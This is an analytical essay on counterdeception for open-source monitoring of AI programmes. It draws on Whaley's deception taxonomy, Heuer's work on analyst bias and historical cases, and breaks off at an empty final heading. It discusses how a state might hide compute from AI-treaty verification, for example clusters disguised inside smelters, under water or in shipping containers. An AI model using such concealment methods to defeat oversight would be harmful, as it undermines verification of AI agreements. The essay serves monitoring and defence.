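# Counterdeception analysis methods for open-source monitoring of AI

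## What counterdeception analysis is and why open-source monitoring of AI needs it

Counterdeception analysis tries to determine whether someone has arranged the available evidence to mislead the people reading it. Intelligence services developed most of its methods while studying wars and arms control, but it applies wherever observers depend on what a rival lets them see. Open-source monitoring of AI needs it because analysts follow a company's or state's AI development through public material, such as papers, job advertisements, trade records, filings and commercial satellite images. The company or state being monitored writes much of this material itself.

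Ministries draft their own press releases, laboratories decide which of their results to publish, and construction firms fill in the permit applications that state what a building is for. Most of these documents are probably accurate, if only because it is hard to recruit engineers or connect a building to the grid while lying about everything. But unlike the rocks a geologist dates, the subjects of monitoring can respond to published methods. A government that reads the literature on satellite monitoring, for example, can move its cooling equipment indoors.

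### The public record on AI

Analysts piece together their picture of an AI programme from roughly the following material.

| Public source | What analysts take it to show |
|---|---|
| Research papers and released models | Which methods a group has mastered and how capable its systems are |
| Job advertisements and hiring | Which skills a programme is building up, and where |
| Customs and sales records | How many AI chips, and how much power and cooling equipment, reached a buyer |
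| Building permits and company filings | The size, owner and timetable of a data centre |
| Commercial satellite images | Construction, cooling plant, substations and power lines |
| Statements by suppliers | Who bought the specialised parts of a data centre |
| News reports and social media | Unexplained building sites, movements of staff, effects of AI in use |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports how much this record reveals when the search concentrates on large and fairly visible facilities. Its figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Epoch found candidate sites in public sources, then confirmed the details from permits, company documents and satellite images. It located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Ownership is easier to establish than location, and Epoch traced 15.7 million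 of the chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, so undiscovered facilities could exist, though the figures do not show that any do.

### Hiding and inflating

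A state may want its AI programme to look smaller than it is, perhaps because it is breaking an agreement or evading export controls. It may also want the programme to look bigger, to frighten a rival or attract investors.

The Soviet Union both hid and exaggerated its military capabilities. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), a history by a former CIA analyst, describes deep underground command posts that the Soviets began building outside Moscow, near Chekov and Sharapovo, in the late 1940s. They disguised the sites to look like research and development facilities in American satellite images. A US Air Force group worked out the real purpose in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of images. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) cites a comparison of Soviet and Chinese habits by the American scholar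 William R. Harris, who listed getting opponents to overestimate Soviet military capabilities as a Soviet practice. A modern counterpart to this exaggeration would be a government that announces a computing cluster and shows visitors a hall half full of empty racks.

These aims call for opposite kinds of suspicion. An analyst who worries only about hiding will keep raising his estimates to allow for what he cannot see, which is the mistake a state that exaggerates its capabilities wants him to make.

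### Denial, deception and channels

Denial means keeping true evidence from an observer. Deception means arranging what the observer sees so that they believe something false. Bruce notes that carefully selected true information can also deceive, and he counts open sources such as social media among the channels for deception. Counterdeception means detecting and seeing through both denial and deception.

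Daniel and colleagues add that a deceiver wants the target to believe something false and to act on that belief in a way that benefits the deceiver. By this standard, the false belief is only the first stage of a successful deception, though people often call a deception successful once the target believes it.

A channel is a route by which evidence reaches the analyst, such as customs data or satellite images. A controlled channel is one where the deceiver can choose or alter that evidence. An indicator is an observation that the analyst takes as evidence for or against a hypothesis. Daniel and colleagues illustrate the process with an amphibious landing. The target reads in a newspaper that the general who should lead the attack is away on other business, hears little military radio traffic, and photographs ships unloading cargo when they should be loading it. He concludes that no attack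 is coming soon. The deceiver planted each piece of evidence but relied on the target to draw that conclusion. The target could also have missed the newspaper, misread the photograph, or dismissed all the evidence, and the deceiver has no sure way of knowing which of these happened.

The same work distinguishes deceptions that leave the observer unsure what to believe from those that make the observer sure of something false. As an example of the first kind, before the Allied landing in Sicily in 1943, the British threatened several other places around the Mediterranean and then staged two postponements of the fake invasions. Later German testimony suggests confusion about both the place and the date. As an example of the second, in 1941 Germany passed off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with invading Britain, and the attack of 22 June took Stalin by surprise. In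 practice, attempts at the second kind often have the first effect, because a target who only half believes the story ends up confused. Whaley's finer categories are independent of this division and sort deceptions by how they hide and what they show.

Confident error is worse for an analyst than uncertainty. An analyst who wrongly believes that the building housing a secret cluster is a desalination plant will stop investigating it, whereas one who can't choose between four possible sites at least knows the problem is unsolved.

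### Base rates and Bayes' rule

How far one indicator should move an analyst's opinion depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often something occurs in the relevant population before anyone considers the particular evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

Cooling towers are a convenient example that involves no deception. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of those that size or smaller. If someone learns only that a building has a cooling tower, how likely is it that the building is large?

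The likelihood ratio is 0.43 divided by 0.03, or about 14, meaning that a large building is about 14 times as likely to have a tower as a smaller one. Suppose that one building in a hundred in the area is large (an invented figure, to keep the arithmetic easy). Among 10,000 buildings, 43 of the 100 large ones and 297 of the 9,900 smaller ones would have a tower, for a total of 340. The chance that this building is large is therefore 43 in 340, or about 13%. The tower raises the chance from 1%, but the building is still probably a small one.

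Bayes' rule is the general form of that calculation. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)]

P(H|E) means "the probability of H, given E". The calculation is shorter in odds form, where the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 14.3 gives about 14 to 99, which is the same 13%. If half the buildings in the area were large, the same tower would have raised the probability to 93%.

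The 43% and 3% figures apply to owners who weren't considering who might count their towers. A deceiver can shift both figures, so any serious calculation has to allow for deception.

Analysts can also overestimate the base rate of deception. Bruce recounts that the staff of James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, had an exaggerated view of Soviet deception as all-pervasive. The defector Yuri Nosenko was suspected of being part of a Soviet master plot for about a decade. Afterwards, many senior officers wanted nothing more to do with the subject, so when the White House asked for better work on Soviet deception in the 1980s, part of the agency resisted because it regarded the threat as imaginary.

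### Where the field comes from

Soviet deception became a pressing concern in Washington during the arms control negotiations of the 1970s. The intelligence agencies had to monitor whether Moscow kept its treaties, and Bruce reports that policymakers worried that camouflage and concealment could undermine this monitoring. Monitoring compliance with AI agreements poses a very similar problem.

The word "counterdeception" is a little older. Barton Whaley recalled in 2006 that Harris coined it in 1968, while the two were brainstorming in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Cyber Counterdeception*, a chapter from the American research organisation MITRE, quotes his account. By November 1973 Harris had written *On Countering Strategic Deception* (Harris, 1973), a hundred-page report on how deception affects warning systems and how one might detect it, using only public sources.

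Whaley, an American political scientist, compared more historical cases than anyone had before. A summary printed with a paper by Davis and Grabo, of the US National Indications Center, describes his analysis of surprise in 168 battles between 1914 and 1968. His annotated bibliography of writings on detecting deception, which MountainRunner's *Detecting Deception* (2009) recommends, is 676 pages long. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, studied the analyst's own mind. He argued that preconceptions mislead people even after someone has warned them of a deception. R. V. Jones, a physicist, ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Ministry during the Second World War. He took a serious interest in practical jokes, whose purpose he thought was to create an incongruity, and some writers credit him with the idea of detecting deception by looking for what does not fit.

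Jones and Whaley believed that the analyst has the advantage over the deceiver, but *Cyber Counterdeception* cites Scot Macdonald, who thinks deceivers generally stay ahead as new tools and channels appear. Daniel and colleagues found that deceptions almost always give the deceiver some advantage. That advantage is hard to measure, as they admit, because a target who already believed the false story might have gone on believing it without the deception.

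### What AI agreements would ask of open sources

Much of the recent writing on how to monitor AI concerns possible international agreements to limit its development. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared facilities, or "dark compute", a critical challenge for such agreements. The people who draft the proposals do not expect open sources alone to be enough to detect these facilities.

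*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six main layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. It lists open-source information and satellite images among 15 supplements that are either too narrow to be conclusive or open to circumvention even when inspectors use them well. According to the paper, open sources can point inspectors to suspect sites, for instance when a news report mentions undeclared construction. They can also reveal a hidden AI system's effects on an economy, science or military power. But evidence of these effects may appear only after the system has done harm or given its owner an unfair lead, and a violator can delay it further by using the system only inside one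 organisation, for example to speed up its own AI research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, divides the work in a similar way. Sales records, satellite images and unusual power consumption flag a site, and inspectors then visit it. The draft suggests inspecting every aluminium smelter, because smelters use about as much electricity as large data centres and a state could convert one into a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) relies less on finding buildings. It favours tracking chips through their narrow supply chain, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many data centres.

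Research is harder to monitor than hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects public sources to work against people who break the rules openly, such as a researcher who publishes forbidden results out of conviction. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses open scientific literature as part of its nuclear safeguards, and Scher thinks the practice would carry over easily to AI research. But he cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight standard AI chips (Nvidia H100s) provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

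Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, judge that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. They base this on a single piece of open research, an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that caught every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Smaller clusters can be hard to recognise, since a hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside. These estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a state is trying to hide its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They describe active concealment as under-investigated and the uncertainty as large.

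An open-source analyst working outside any agreement has no inspectors to send and must judge from the public record whether someone has tampered with it. The analyst is helped by the amount of work concealment takes. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that puts a data centre under water to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and those companies have employees who might talk. A deceiving state also has to keep its story consistent. According to Wirtz, in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, many ministries and agencies must coordinate to make public statements, press articles and internet communications fit the story while they stop accurate information from reaching the target.

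## Know how deceptions are built: Whaley's theory and historical cases

Barton Whaley held that every deception, from a card trick to an invasion, hides something real and shows something false. He set out the idea in 1982, both in *Toward a General Theory of Deception* and in a book with J. Bowyer Bell that was later republished as *Cheating and Deception*. In that book, Bell and Whaley complained that many people thought studying cheating was dangerous, perhaps immoral, and certainly not worth funding. Perhaps partly for that reason, the field still relies heavily on a few counts of historical cases, most of them compiled by Whaley.

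### Six ways of hiding and showing

Whaley distinguishes three ways of hiding the real and three ways of showing the false. Pappa and Dirie (2025), who start from his scheme to design deceptions, call the hiding "dissimulating" and the showing "simulating". All the AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Method | What the deceiver does | Hypothetical illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hides) | Makes the real thing invisible, often by blending it into its background | A laboratory stops publishing on one subject, and its staff delete the project from their online profiles |
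| Repackaging (hides) | Disguises the real thing as something else | A ministry builds a training cluster inside an aluminium smelter, which accounts for the power lines and the heat |
| Dazzling (hides) | Confuses the observer about a thing he knows is there | A company shuttles chips among forty subsidiaries, so that customs records show plenty of chips but nobody can count them |
| Mimicking (shows) | Makes a false thing by copying a real one | A developer releases a lightly altered foreign model as proof that it can train its own |
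| Inventing (shows) | Fabricates something that has no original | A state publishes test results for a model that does not exist |
| Decoying (shows) | Draws attention to a false alternative | A state fences and guards an empty site while it equips another one |

The methods overlap in practice. The cluster in the smelter is repackaged computing equipment, but the building also mimics a working smelter. People who apply the scheme also sometimes disagree on the labels. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, gives an example of masking in which a news item quotes Gerhard Schröder, the former German chancellor, calling Russia's takeover of Crimea legitimate. That label fits because the item leaves out his posts at Russian state-controlled energy companies. The same page also lists as masking a claim by Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus, that Western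 armies were at his borders. Decoying would be a better label for that claim, since it distracted attention from protests against him.

The methods create different problems for an analyst. Masking leaves a gap in the record that he has to notice. Repackaging leaves nearly all the evidence in place with the wrong explanation attached. The smelter's power lines and heat are real, so another satellite image of them adds nothing, but finding out whether the plant sells any aluminium would help a good deal. Dazzling lets the analyst see that the thing exists but confuses his estimate of its size or location. The three ways of showing the false all require the deceiver to supply supporting detail. An invented model needs developers, users and a training site, and Whaley's rules for detecting deception rely on the mistakes people make when they supply such details.

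None of this proves that there are exactly six methods. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on human performance, recounts that psychologists around 1900 tried to base a general account of deception on stage magic, and doubts that magic is the best model. Unlike a magician's audience, which watches for a few minutes from where the magician wants it to sit, an analyst can check again with another satellite pass next month or phone the aluminium buyers.

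### Steering the victim to a wrong answer

Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) describes how a planner builds a deception. The planner first makes sure that the victim faces more than one plausible explanation. If the victim already suspects the truth, the planner supplies an alternative and then makes the evidence favour it.

The most elegant version offers exactly two explanations, one true and one false. It is fragile, because a victim who overlooks the false explanation has only the truth left. Whaley therefore recommends adding another false explanation, so that a victim who misses the main one still has to guess. A planner can also nest one deception inside another. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used separate deceptions to protect their overall strategy, the plan to cross the Channel, and the landing itself. If the Germans had seen through the outermost deception, they could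 still have been wrong about where the troops would land.

A victim who suspects deception can act on his best guess, prepare for every possibility, choose at random, or panic. Whaley thinks preparing for everything makes sense only when survival is at stake and the victim is several times stronger than his opponent. An open-source analyst can do it more easily than a general because he spreads working hours and image purchases, rather than divisions of troops, across the candidate sites. He can watch four of them for years.

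The false explanation should preferably be something the victim already believes, because it is easier to keep people in a belief than to talk them out of one. Students of deception call this Magruder's principle. Daniel and colleagues give the example of Stalin, who in 1941 expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before any attack. The German deception built on that expectation, and he waited for an ultimatum that never came. In 1944 the Allies encouraged the German belief that the main invasion would come at Calais, and powerful German forces stayed near Calais waiting for it for six weeks after the Normandy landings.

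Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, describes a case in which British intelligence had secretly taken control of a number of German spies and wanted to discredit one of them so that the others would look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing in him however blatantly he behaved. Heuer explains this by the way people fit new evidence to what they already think.

Suppose most observers believe export controls have left a state well behind in AI. If that state wanted to hide a large cluster, it would need to invent very little. It could release a mediocre model, let its officials complain about the chip shortage, and leave the observers' belief uncorrected. None of this would look suspicious, so the deception would be hard to detect. If observers thought the state was ahead, the same principle would make it easier for the state to exaggerate its capabilities.

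### How often deception worked

Attackers had good reason to seek surprise. A summary of Whaley's research, printed with Davis and Grabo's paper in *Deception*, gives average casualty ratios of 15 to 1 in the attacker's favour with surprise and 1.7 to 1 without it. Attackers lost one of the 50 battles that began with intense surprise and 30 of the 50 that began without surprise.

The best-known figures on deception itself come from Whaley's *Stratagem*, which compiles 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. According to Heuer, who cites the book, deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited the victim's preconceptions. No attacker kept his secret perfectly. Every victim had some warning, though some warnings were more specific than others, and nearly all were still surprised.

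Bruce recounts that the CIA's Office of Research and Development lacked its own expertise on deception and hired consultants in the late 1970s to study it. One of the resulting studies, *Deception Maxims* (1980), covers a larger collection of 232 engagements from 1914 to 1973. Surprise occurred in about 93% of the engagements with deception and in 31% of those without.

The same study offers a test of Magruder's principle. When the deception fitted what the victim believed, surprise followed in 106 of 110 engagements (96%), compared with 17 of 21 (81%) when it went against his beliefs. If the engagements were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time. This gives the principle some support, but not much, because the comparison rests on only eight failures, four in each group. Surprise was still common when the deception went against the victim's beliefs,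 so an analyst who trusted evidence because it contradicted his expectations, reasoning that a deceiver would have confirmed them, would have been wrong in most of those 21 engagements.

Deceivers played to existing beliefs about five times as often as they played against them (110 cases versus 21), which is perhaps more informative than the success rates.

### How cases got onto the list

The way Whaley chose his cases affects how far these percentages can be trusted. He listed every case he could find of strategic surprise or deception that opened a war, a campaign or a major battle, so the list excludes battles with neither.

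Whaley's own table shows the effect. It covers 67 of his 68 cases, because he added the last one, the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, too late to include it in all the calculations. Surprise and deception occurred together in 49 cases, surprise alone in 11, and deception alone in 7. Attackers who used deception therefore achieved surprise in 49 of 56 cases (87.5%), while those who used none achieved it in 11 of 11. The sample excluded attackers who used no deception and achieved no surprise, so these rates don't show that deception makes surprise less likely.

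For comparison, Whaley also collected 47 smaller, tactical cases of surprise or deception and 53 operations that involved neither. Across all his cases, surprise occurred in 74 of 84 operations with deception (88%) and in 30 of 83 without (36%). These rates look far more sensible, and they resemble the 93% and 31% in *Deception Maxims*, but the 36% depends on how many operations with neither surprise nor deception Whaley included. Another 500 would have lowered it to 5%. He had no rule for how many to include, and he says the tactical examples are neither a statistical sample nor a complete inventory.

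Whaley's search method creates a further bias. Only six of his cases were already labelled as deception when he came across them. For the others, he adopted a rule of thumb about halfway through the research. Wherever a source reported surprise, he looked closely for deception and then tried to confirm it from independent sources. This is a sensible way to find deceptions that historians have missed, but a poor way to measure how often surprise and deception occur together, because he had less reason to search the unsurprising battles as hard. The summary printed with Davis and Grabo counts deception as a main or significant factor in 82% of strategic surprises, and the true share may well be lower.

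Failed deceptions can be missing from Whaley's data. In 1943 the Allies mounted Operation COCKADE, a set of feigned invasion threats meant to pin down German forces in western Europe. The Germans didn't react as the planners had hoped, no battle followed, and COCKADE is not among Whaley's cases. Nobody knows how many other failures are missing, but including them would lower the success rate. *Deception Maxims* has a similar problem, because a database of engagements is likely to miss deceptions that didn't lead to one.

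Surprise is also a doubtful measure of a deception's success. Whaley lists other causes of surprise, including good secrecy, the victim's own mistaken ideas, and a victim who sees the attack coming but cannot move his forces in time. If the victim never notices the attacker's false story but is surprised for another reason, the case still counts as deception followed by surprise. A deception can also work without causing surprise. In 1940 Hitler dropped his plan to invade Britain but kept up the pretence that he was about to, and the British believed it for more than a year. There was no surprise because there was no attack. Such cases may be why Heuer's 91% is higher than the 87.5% in Whaley's table, though neither man says so.

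The cases support a more modest conclusion than the percentages suggest. Attackers deceived their opponents many times, in most of the sixteen wars that Whaley examined, and often with crude methods. Skill at deception was no protection, since the British, whom Whaley considers masters of it, fell for what he calls a flimsy German campaign. Analysts therefore have no grounds for assuming that they would notice a deception.

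### Ten leaked plans

Heuer also reports a finding of Whaley's that is directly relevant to leaked documents. In ten cases, the enemy obtained a detailed plan of attack beforehand. Five of the plans were genuine and five were planted forgeries. The recipients believed all five forgeries and rejected four of the five genuine plans as fakes.

They were right once in ten attempts. Tossing a coin for each document would produce a score that low only about one time in a hundred.

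A forged plan will often look more plausible than the real one because the forger writes it to match what a particular reader expects. The attacker may have chosen the real plan precisely because nobody expects it.

But selection bias could produce much of the same pattern. If a victim believes a genuine leaked plan, he prepares for the attack, and the attacker loses his surprise or calls the operation off, so the episode is less likely to appear in a collection of surprises. A forgery that the victim rejects may be missing for the same reason. If the ten cases come from the same collection as the others, as seems likely, four in five is not a reliable estimate of how often people reject genuine leaks.

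In November 1977 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he intended to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that the announcement was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an attack, but Sadat did make the visit. Heuer suspects that such false alarms are common and that we rarely hear about them because historians prefer to study actual deceptions.

An analyst who receives a leaked memo about the size of a state's computing cluster is in much the same position as those ten recipients. If the memo confirms his estimate, he will want to believe it, and if it gives a figure five times as high, he will probably suspect that it was planted. In either case, its agreement with his estimate is a poor guide to whether it is genuine. He would do better to ask who could have written it, who gains if he believes it, and whether it mentions anything he can check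 elsewhere, such as a delivery or a substation.

### From battles to research programmes

Whaley's list contains one case that grew out of a secret research programme, the American atomic bomb, which he enters under Hiroshima, 6 August 1945. He includes it because the programme ended in a surprise attack. If the United States had built the bomb in secret and never used it, his criteria would have excluded it. For the same reason, such a list would miss hidden AI development that never leads to a sudden, visible event.

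The success rates therefore do not transfer. They also don't measure how likely a state is to attempt deception, which someone watching its AI programme needs to know first. The 91% is the share of attempted deceptions that succeeded, and a collection containing only deceptions cannot show how often states attempt them. That base rate probably varies a lot. Monroe (2012), in *Deception*, a thesis on American military practice, finds that US Army doctrine has at times emphasised deception and at times ignored it. He attributes the changes mainly to an American preference for wearing the enemy down by destruction, and to how the army saw the balance of power with US adversaries. If one army's interest in deception can change that much, a rate taken from two world wars is a weak basis for judging a technology ministry in peacetime.

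Whaley's categories of what a deceiver hides carry over better to AI monitoring. Davis and Grabo report his list for military attacks: whether an attack is coming, when, where, with what strength, and in what style. A state could likewise conceal whether it has an advanced AI programme, when a training run will finish, where its computers are, how many it has, and which methods it uses. Davis and Grabo, whose job was to warn of attacks, thought the worst failures were those where nobody realised an attack was coming. The equivalent failure in AI monitoring is to miss a programme because nobody is looking for it, which is worse than miscounting a known programme's chips by 20%.

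Their account of the invasion of Czechoslovakia may be the most useful precedent for long-term monitoring. In the summer of 1968, the Soviet Union announced a series of military exercises as cover for its troop movements. Many American analysts understandably accepted the announcements and reported the exercises as fact, because the Soviet Union had announced its major exercises in Europe for years, and each time an exercise had taken place where and when announced. Some analysts still described the 1968 exercises as real after the invasion.

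A government that constantly lies loses the credibility it needs for an important lie, so most of what it publishes has to be true. Whaley points out that Soviet newspapers carried guidance to the party's own officials, so filling them with falsehoods would have confused the people who had to carry out policy. Even Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, let the German press and radio be used for major strategic deceptions only briefly, in 1941 and again in 1942. Procurement notices and technical standards for data centres also have domestic readers who need them to be accurate, so an analyst can usually rely on them. But a long record of accuracy does not guarantee that the next filing is true, and a state with one very large thing to hide would probably choose a channel with an excellent record.

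A military deception has to last until the attack, or for a few weeks after it, and then events expose it. Daniel and colleagues observe that almost all deceptions are exposed eventually, and that the deceiver needs only to delay exposure until he has benefited. By contrast, the owner of a hidden cluster must keep the story intact for as long as the cluster is useful, through changes of staff, repairs and new deliveries of chips, and each of these gives the analyst another chance to detect it. But if the analyst is fooled, no event like an invasion will show him that he was wrong. The British believed in the German invasion plan for more than a year with nothing to correct them, and the disguise of the Soviet command posts outside Moscow held for about three decades.

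## Examine your own expectations: Heuer on why analysts are deceived

Heuer begins with the analyst's own mind because a deceiver who builds on his target's beliefs has to know what they are, and the target often doesn't know them himself. His 1981 paper applies experimental psychology to the detection of deception, and most of its conclusions are discouraging. The mental habits he describes make analysts easier to deceive and also more likely to see deception where there is none.

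Heuer uses "bias" to mean an error that goes predictably in one direction. He concentrates on errors that come from how people process information. Honest and clever analysts make these errors too.

### What people expect, they see

People need more information, and clearer information, to recognise something unexpected than something expected. The vaguer the evidence, the more they rely on their expectations. Heuer cites an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, who showed people pictures of common objects that came slowly into focus. Those who first saw a picture badly blurred took longer to recognise it than those who started with a clearer view, probably because they had to abandon their early guesses. An analyst who has followed a country's AI programme since the first rumours is like the people who started with the blurred picture. A newcomer who reads the whole file in a week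 may see the programme more accurately, despite knowing less about it.

New evidence often fails to correct a first impression because it arrives in small pieces. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, American analysts hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before. No single report was odd enough to change their minds, and they did not consider all the reports together. A deceiver can exploit this habit by making changes slowly, for example by adding one hall a year to a supposed warehouse complex.

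Anchoring has a similar effect on numbers. People start from an initial figure and adjust it too little when they learn more. If an analyst has put a state's stock at 50,000 AI chips and then finds good evidence for 200,000, he may raise his estimate only to 80,000. A state that wants to look weak could exploit this by publishing a low figure first. Heuer suggests setting aside all earlier estimates and working the problem out from scratch, but he admits that no experiment shows this is possible. He also suggests formal Bayesian calculation, which makes the analyst state how much each piece of evidence should change his estimate.

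A deceiver who needs to change the target's mind has to overcome the same resistance. Heuer thinks the deceiver should start with strong, obvious evidence that the target cannot ignore, then quickly add supporting items. If the dramatic evidence comes last, the target may already have forgotten or misread the early hints. A startling leak followed within days by several confirming reports would fit this pattern, but so would an ordinary scoop that other journalists followed up.

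### Mistakes in weighing evidence

People have more confidence in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger body that contains some contradictions. Heuer compares this to tossing a coin, where two or three heads in a row are common and a poor guide to what a longer run would show. Similarly, three reports that agree about a secretive ministry can feel more convincing than thirty of which five disagree, though the thirty are usually better evidence. A deceiver therefore tries to control as many channels as he can. He can succeed with very little information, as long as the target receives nothing credible that contradicts it.

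Analysts also tend to treat fairly reliable evidence as certain. Once they decide to believe a source, they forget their doubts about it. Suppose a conclusion depends on three independent reports, each with an 80% chance of being accurate. An analyst who has accepted each report will feel nearly sure of the conclusion, even though the chance that all three are accurate is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A deceiver therefore only needs to make a source believable enough for the analyst to accept it.

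Missing evidence is even harder to take into account. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested this with a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car that will not start. One group saw the full diagram, and another saw a version without several of the main causes. Both groups estimated what share of failures each branch accounted for. People with the full diagram assigned about 8% to "all other problems". People with the shortened diagram should have assigned about 47%, because that category now included the missing causes, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing.

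Heuer concludes that analysts are more likely to catch a deceiver through his mistakes than through his omissions. He recommends that they ask what they could observe if the adversary were doing what they fear, how likely they would be to observe it, and what to infer if they don't.

Finding no trace of an activity can be strong or very weak evidence against it, depending on how likely the search was to find one if the activity were real. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst gives a secret computing cluster a 50% chance of existing, and that a misleading trace would turn up 10% of the time if there were no cluster. If outsiders would find a trace of a real cluster 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability from 50% to 10%. If they would find one only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to just 47%.

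Finally, impressions persist after the evidence that created them is discredited. In an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The experimenters told one randomly chosen group that it had done well and another that it had done badly, then revealed that they had made up the results. Both the participants and people who had only watched kept their impressions of the participants' ability. Heuer tentatively suggests that people invent reasons for what they learn, and that these reasons still seem plausible after the information turns out to be false.

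A deceiver can therefore benefit from a double agent's reports even after the other side exposes the agent. An open-source analyst faces the same problem when he learns that someone has doctored a set of customs records. Deleting the records from his notes does not remove their influence on his estimate. He has to redo the estimate without them, and it is preferable that he also ask a colleague who never saw them to make one.

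### Seeing deception that is not there

Seeing deception where there is none is as serious an error as missing it. People dislike explaining events by chance, and they overestimate how far governments follow coherent plans. An apparent scheme may be a blunder, a misunderstood order or a compromise between departments. Deception is an attractive explanation because it makes everything deliberate. It also flatters analysts because, as Heuer notes, their colleagues often regard uncovering a deception as a sign of penetrating analysis.

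Successful deceptions are also easier to recall than the many occasions when nobody attempted deception, so anyone who has just read about Whaley's 68 cases will probably overestimate how often states deceive.

An analyst who assumes deception can make almost any evidence fit. He can interpret a state's detailed AI papers as an attempt to lull its rivals, and he can interpret a halt in publication as a sign that it is hiding something. Because deception could explain either observation, neither one supports it.

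Heuer saw where such reasoning could lead in the CIA's dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector whom Angleton's staff suspected for years. Nosenko claimed inside knowledge about an alleged Soviet mole in the CIA and about the Soviet Union's denial that it had any part in President Kennedy's assassination. His case officer, Tennent Bagley, concluded that the KGB had sent him, and made that argument in a document known as the "Thousand Pager". Bruce Solie, of the CIA's Office of Security, argued that Nosenko was a genuine defector.

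In the CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, a colleague recalls that Heuer first found Bagley persuasive but later agreed with Solie. Heuer wondered how two opposed arguments could both seem so convincing. When he went through them again, he decided that each man had argued like a lawyer, selecting the evidence that suited his conclusion.

Another defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had strengthened the suspicions of Soviet deception. His analysis of KGB operations fitted Angleton's theories completely, according to *The Monster Plot* (2011). That agreement was weak evidence for the theories, because a source can agree with his listener even when the listener is wrong. The suspicion also did harm. A declassified CIA history reports that "mirror reading", its name for the method of analysis that many officers in the Soviet division used in the 1960s, impeded the development of new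 sources. An agency that suspects every volunteer of being a plant ends up with fewer sources, which helps an adversary keep its secrets.

The Israeli reading of Anwar Sadat's offer in 1977 had better grounds, because Egypt had surprised Israel with a war only four years earlier. On 9 November Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he would go anywhere for peace, even to the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Eliyahu Ben-Elissar, then chief of staff to Prime Minister Menachem Begin, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Events Fail to Live Up to Sadat's Initiative* (1987) that at first nobody believed Sadat, not even his closest advisers.

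The Israeli government did have contrary evidence. Documents listed in Israel State Archives' *No More War* (2017) describe secret contacts in September, when Egypt proposed a meeting between Sadat and Begin. Israeli foreign minister Moshe Dayan then met Egyptian deputy prime minister Hassan Tuhami in Morocco. Tuhami said Sadat would meet Begin only after Begin agreed in principle to withdraw from occupied Arab territory, so the talks made a visit more plausible but did not show that one was imminent.

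Before Sadat's visit to Israel in 1977, Israel and Egypt each saw the other's precautions as a possible threat. The day before he was due to arrive, Israeli military intelligence reported heavy Egyptian forces moving towards the Suez Canal. One minister suggested a partial mobilisation, but Begin went ahead with the visit. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *1977*, the Israelis later learned that Egypt had moved its troops because it had discovered Israeli manoeuvres in Sinai and suspected that Israel was preparing something.

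After Sadat went home, Israel's generals still disagreed about whether his visit was sincere or a "brilliant" trick, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reveals new details on Sadat's historic visit to Israel* (2017). His arrival had disproved the idea that he would not come, but anyone who still suspected deception could treat the visit as part of it. Ministers who had met the Egyptian delegation told the cabinet on 24 November that the Egyptians genuinely wanted an agreement.

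Israel also prepared in case it was wrong. The army's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, told the generals that he had orders to prepare the war reserve stores units for war, according to minutes in Ynetnews' *Hours after Sadat visit, IDF generals questioned Egypt's intentions*. A government can reasonably accept an offer while preparing for betrayal, as long as its preparations do not frighten the other side into attacking. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

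### The alertness paradox

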